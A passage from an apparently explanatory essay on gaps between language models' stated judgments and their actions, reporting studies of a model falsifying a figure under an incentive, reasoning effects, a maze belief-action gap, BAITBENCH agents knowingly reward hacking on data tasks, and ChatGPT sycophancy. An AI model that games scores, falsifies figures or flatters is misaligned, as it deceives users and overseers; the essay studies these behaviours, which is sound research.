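| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Meta | 2.8 | 2.0 to 3.6 |
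| OLMo-3-7B-Instruct | Ai2 | 1.8 | 0.8 to 2.9 |
| Tulu 3, from the same starting weights as Meta's model | Ai2 | 0.1 | −0.7 to 1.0 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, without reasoning | OpenAI | −0.1 | −1.1 to 0.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Alibaba | −0.8 | −2.3 to 0.9 |

When instructed in the prompt to take the wrong action, all five models without a detectable gap became at least 50 points more likely to take it, so they weren't simply insensitive to the prompt.

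The difference between Meta's model and Tulu 3 must come from post-training, and it appears early. Tulu 3 had no gap after its first stage of post-training, in which a model learns to imitate good answers. OLMo-3 already had a gap after that stage, and later stages changed it little.

After later training on pairs of better and worse answers, both of Ai2's models leaned slightly further towards the advantageous option when they had to act, even when nothing was at stake. The shift was 1.1 points in OLMo-3 and 1.7 in Tulu 3. Nobody has yet identified which part of post-training produces or prevents the gap. Meta's and Ai2's recipes differ in their data, their methods and many other ways.

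Reblitz-Richardson prefers a non-moral explanation, that post-training may teach a model to pursue whatever goal its prompt supplies. The sentence about the bonus gives a goal to the model that has to act as Dana, but not to the model that only judges her. If so, the acting model is able to enter the true figure. It has some motive to be honest, since it doesn't always falsify the figure, but that motive is too weak to make it honest reliably.

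### Does thinking first help?

Reasoning about the stakes before acting, instead of writing a neutral restatement of the situation, lowered the probability of the wrong choice by 35 points in Meta's model and by about 8 in OLMo-3. (OLMo-3 ran out of space before finishing its reasoning 92% of the time, so its smaller effect may mean little.)

Thinking cut the probability of the wrong choice to roughly 30% of its previous level in Meta's model and 72% in OLMo-3. The proportion was about the same with or without the incentive, so thinking seems to make wrong choices less likely in general, and there is no clear sign that it specifically counters the incentive.

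In OLMo-3, just starting the neutral restatement with a sentence that named the relevant norm had about a third of the effect. Such a sentence can apparently change behaviour even when the model hasn't reasoned its way to it.

Acting on a stated judgment helps only if the judgment is good. Reblitz-Richardson built another 264 scenarios in which following a written approval rule would let a stranger suffer a loss. The model could follow the rule, break it openly to prevent the loss, or contact the person in charge, who wouldn't act in time. When GPT-OSS-20B chose immediately, it broke the rule to protect the stranger in 140 of 258 usable scenarios. After reasoning, it did so in 65. The judgments it gave separately usually agreed with the choices it made after reasoning, so in these scenarios reasoning made its actions fit its judgments better but led it to protect fewer people. Reblitz-Richardson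 checked ten scenarios by hand and favoured breaking the rule in nine.

In *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models*, Rakshit, Zhang and Shen (2026) report that thinking first can also widen the gap. They used 4,941 situations in which someone wants advice. A model first said which of ten values, such as security, achievement and benevolence, it would encourage in its advice. It then gave the advice, either immediately or after four steps of reasoning. The score measures how well the values in the advice matched the ones the model had stated, where 1 is a perfect match:

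| Model | Immediate advice | After reasoning | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.453 | 0.415 | 0.303 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.477 | 0.432 | 0.284 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.442 | 0.399 | 0.302 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 0.477 | 0.498 | 0.307 |

Three of the four models did worse after reasoning. In GPT-4o, values such as power and achievement often appeared in the reasoning but not in the advice.

This doesn't really contradict the results about Dana. A model that considers a person's ambitions and then leaves them out of its advice may have decided that they mattered less in this case, without giving in to anything. Dana's scenario has a wrong option and pressure to take it, whereas advice can depart from a general list of values for good reasons. The comparison also had no neutral writing task, so the extra text in between, rather than the content of the reasoning, could have lowered the scores.

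Rakshit and colleagues also tried two ways of narrowing the gap between GPT-4o's stated values and its advice. A group of models checked either its reasoning or its finished advice against those values and asked for repairs. Repairing the reasoning raised the score only from 0.432 to 0.444, while rewriting the advice raised it from 0.451 to 0.577. The same value detector guided the rewriting and did the scoring, which inflates the result, but human judges also preferred the rewritten advice in about two thirds of the comparisons that weren't ties. So GPT-4o could express its stated values when other models pointed out what was missing, which is more like getting outside help than exercising self-control.

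The gap isn't peculiar to morals. In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had GPT-OSS-20B find its way through a small maze, collecting a key to open a door. They estimated from its activations where it took itself to be, and from its moves which positions it preferred. They then calculated

*R* = expected value of the best move − expected value of the move it made,

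using the model's estimated beliefs and preferences for both values. *R* averaged 0.467 when the model had to move at once and 0.268 after it had reasoned.

The first figure deserves little weight, because the estimated preferences behind it predicted only 29% of the model's moves, and guessing among four directions would get 25%. They predicted 45% after the model had reasoned. The examples are more striking. In three cases, the model walked into a wall that it had correctly reported, in a separate run, was blocking the way. Because the runs were separate, the information may not have been available to it in the same form when it moved.

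Okcu and colleagues also found that the model's written reasoning strongly influenced its moves. They interrupted the reasoning and added the claim that the model's second-choice move was correct. When the model gave its eventual move a probability below 70%, it always switched. Even at 95% or more, it switched in 62.5% of cases. Adding a neutral sentence instead changed its choice less than 10% of the time.

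This is evidence that what a model writes can affect what it does. If a model wrote that it was about to flatter someone, that sentence could well affect its next move. But the researchers' sentence worked without giving any reason for the move it recommended, so a rationalisation might work just as well as an insight.

### Taking a shortcut knowingly

Reward hacking means getting a high score in a way that defeats the score's purpose. It resembles the smoker's predicament more than the maze does, because the shortcut offers the model something it has been instructed to pursue. In *BAITBENCH*, Prasad, Anto and colleagues (2026) planted shortcuts in three data-analysis tasks and gave the tasks to seven AI agents, language models that can write and run programs.

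In one of these tasks, the agent has to predict a number for each row of a table. Suppose that the rows are readings from machines (the researchers' data were artificial, and the machines are only an illustration). The number is

*y* = what the measurements predict + a quirk of this machine + noise.

An honest method learns from the measurements. But the same machines appear in the training data and the public test, so an agent can score much better by looking up each machine's quirk. This shortcut is useless on new machines, and a hidden test contains only those, so an agent that has used it does far worse on the hidden test than on the public one.

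Language models acting as judges classified 57.1% of the runs as reward hacking. The judges were two of the tested models, but a judge from an unrelated family gave a similar figure, 59.5%. The rate was 82.5% on the task with the repeated machines and 16.3% on a task in which the data were pure noise and the honest answer was that nothing could be predicted.

Most agents seem to have known what they were doing. Another judge looked for signs of awareness in the runs that both original judges had called reward hacking, and found them in 88% to 100% of these runs for six of the seven agents. The seventh, Kimi K2.5, showed signs of awareness in 18 of 34.

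But a model can be aware of the shortcut without disapproving of it. DeepSeek V4 Pro described the shortcut as a successful strategy in 77.9% of its reward-hacking runs. An agent that does this resembles Frankfurt's willing addict, and its behaviour doesn't show whether it could have resisted. An agent that questions its own method and then submits the result is a better candidate for akrasia.

These figures also can't show whether awareness helps agents resist, because the judge looked only at runs that had ended in reward hacking. Even if agents usually avoided a shortcut once they noticed it, nearly every agent that took one might still have noticed it, and those that resisted wouldn't be counted.

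The effect of an added rule is more informative. In half of the runs, the instructions only asked for a good public score. In the other half, they also warned against shortcuts of just these kinds:

| Agent | Reward hacking without the rule | With the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.9% | 73.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 73.9% | 65.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 67.8% | 62.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 66.1% | 58.3% |
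| GPT-5.4 | 62.2% | 37.8% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 51.1% | 59.4% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 20.5% | 21.1% |

(Kimi's low rates are partly due to its recording no experiments at all in more than half of its runs.)

On average, the rule reduced reward hacking by 6.2 points, and much of that reduction came from GPT-5.4. It evidently could avoid the shortcuts, and often did once it had a reason to. The other agents could sometimes avoid them too, since each took the shortcut in some runs but not in others of the same design. For them, the rule seems to have been too weak a motive against the instruction to raise the score. Some may also have accepted the rule without recognising that their own program broke it, like Aristotle's akratic person, who accepts a rule against eating sweets but doesn't recognise that the food in front of him is a sweet.

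Prasad and colleagues tried to prompt that thought by asking agents to label each experiment as valid or not when they recorded it, and to justify the label briefly. Among runs with at least one recorded experiment, agents engaged in reward hacking in 56.3% with this requirement and 55.6% without it.

This comparison is close to the with-and-without test, and the result is discouraging. But it includes only 71 runs with the requirement and 63 without, so it could easily have missed a difference of ten points in either direction. An agent can also fill in a label without recognising anything. To find out what recognition does, the researchers would need to compare runs in which the agent correctly marked its own method as invalid with otherwise identical runs in which it had no chance to do so.

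### How OpenAI made ChatGPT flatter less

To reduce ChatGPT's flattery, OpenAI first changed the system prompt, the instructions given to the model before each conversation. This was a stopgap, and a day later OpenAI began restoring the previous version of the model. It didn't wait for ChatGPT to act on what it could say about flattery. If the agents in BAITBENCH are a guide, an instruction can help a good deal in one model and hardly at all in another.

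OpenAI then changed its training for GPT-5, released in August 2025, by using examples that would normally lead a model to agree too readily and teaching it not to. In OpenAI's own tests, with prompts designed to invite flattery, sycophantic replies fell from 14.5% to under 6%. The 14.5% was for a recent version of GPT-4o, not the one OpenAI had withdrawn, which was presumably more sycophantic.

The model could produce less flattering replies after more training, but that doesn't mean GPT-4o could have produced them by recognising its drive to flatter. The training may have weakened that drive, and OpenAI's figures can't show whether recognition played any part.

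Models still flattered people in 2026. Vennemeyer and colleagues measured a 15.1% rate of excessive praise in GPT-5.4, but they used a different test and standard, so the result doesn't show that OpenAI's improvement was lost. GPT-5.4 also responded best of the agents to the rule against shortcuts, so a model can evidently be fairly good at avoiding one thing it has been told is wrong and still praise people too much.
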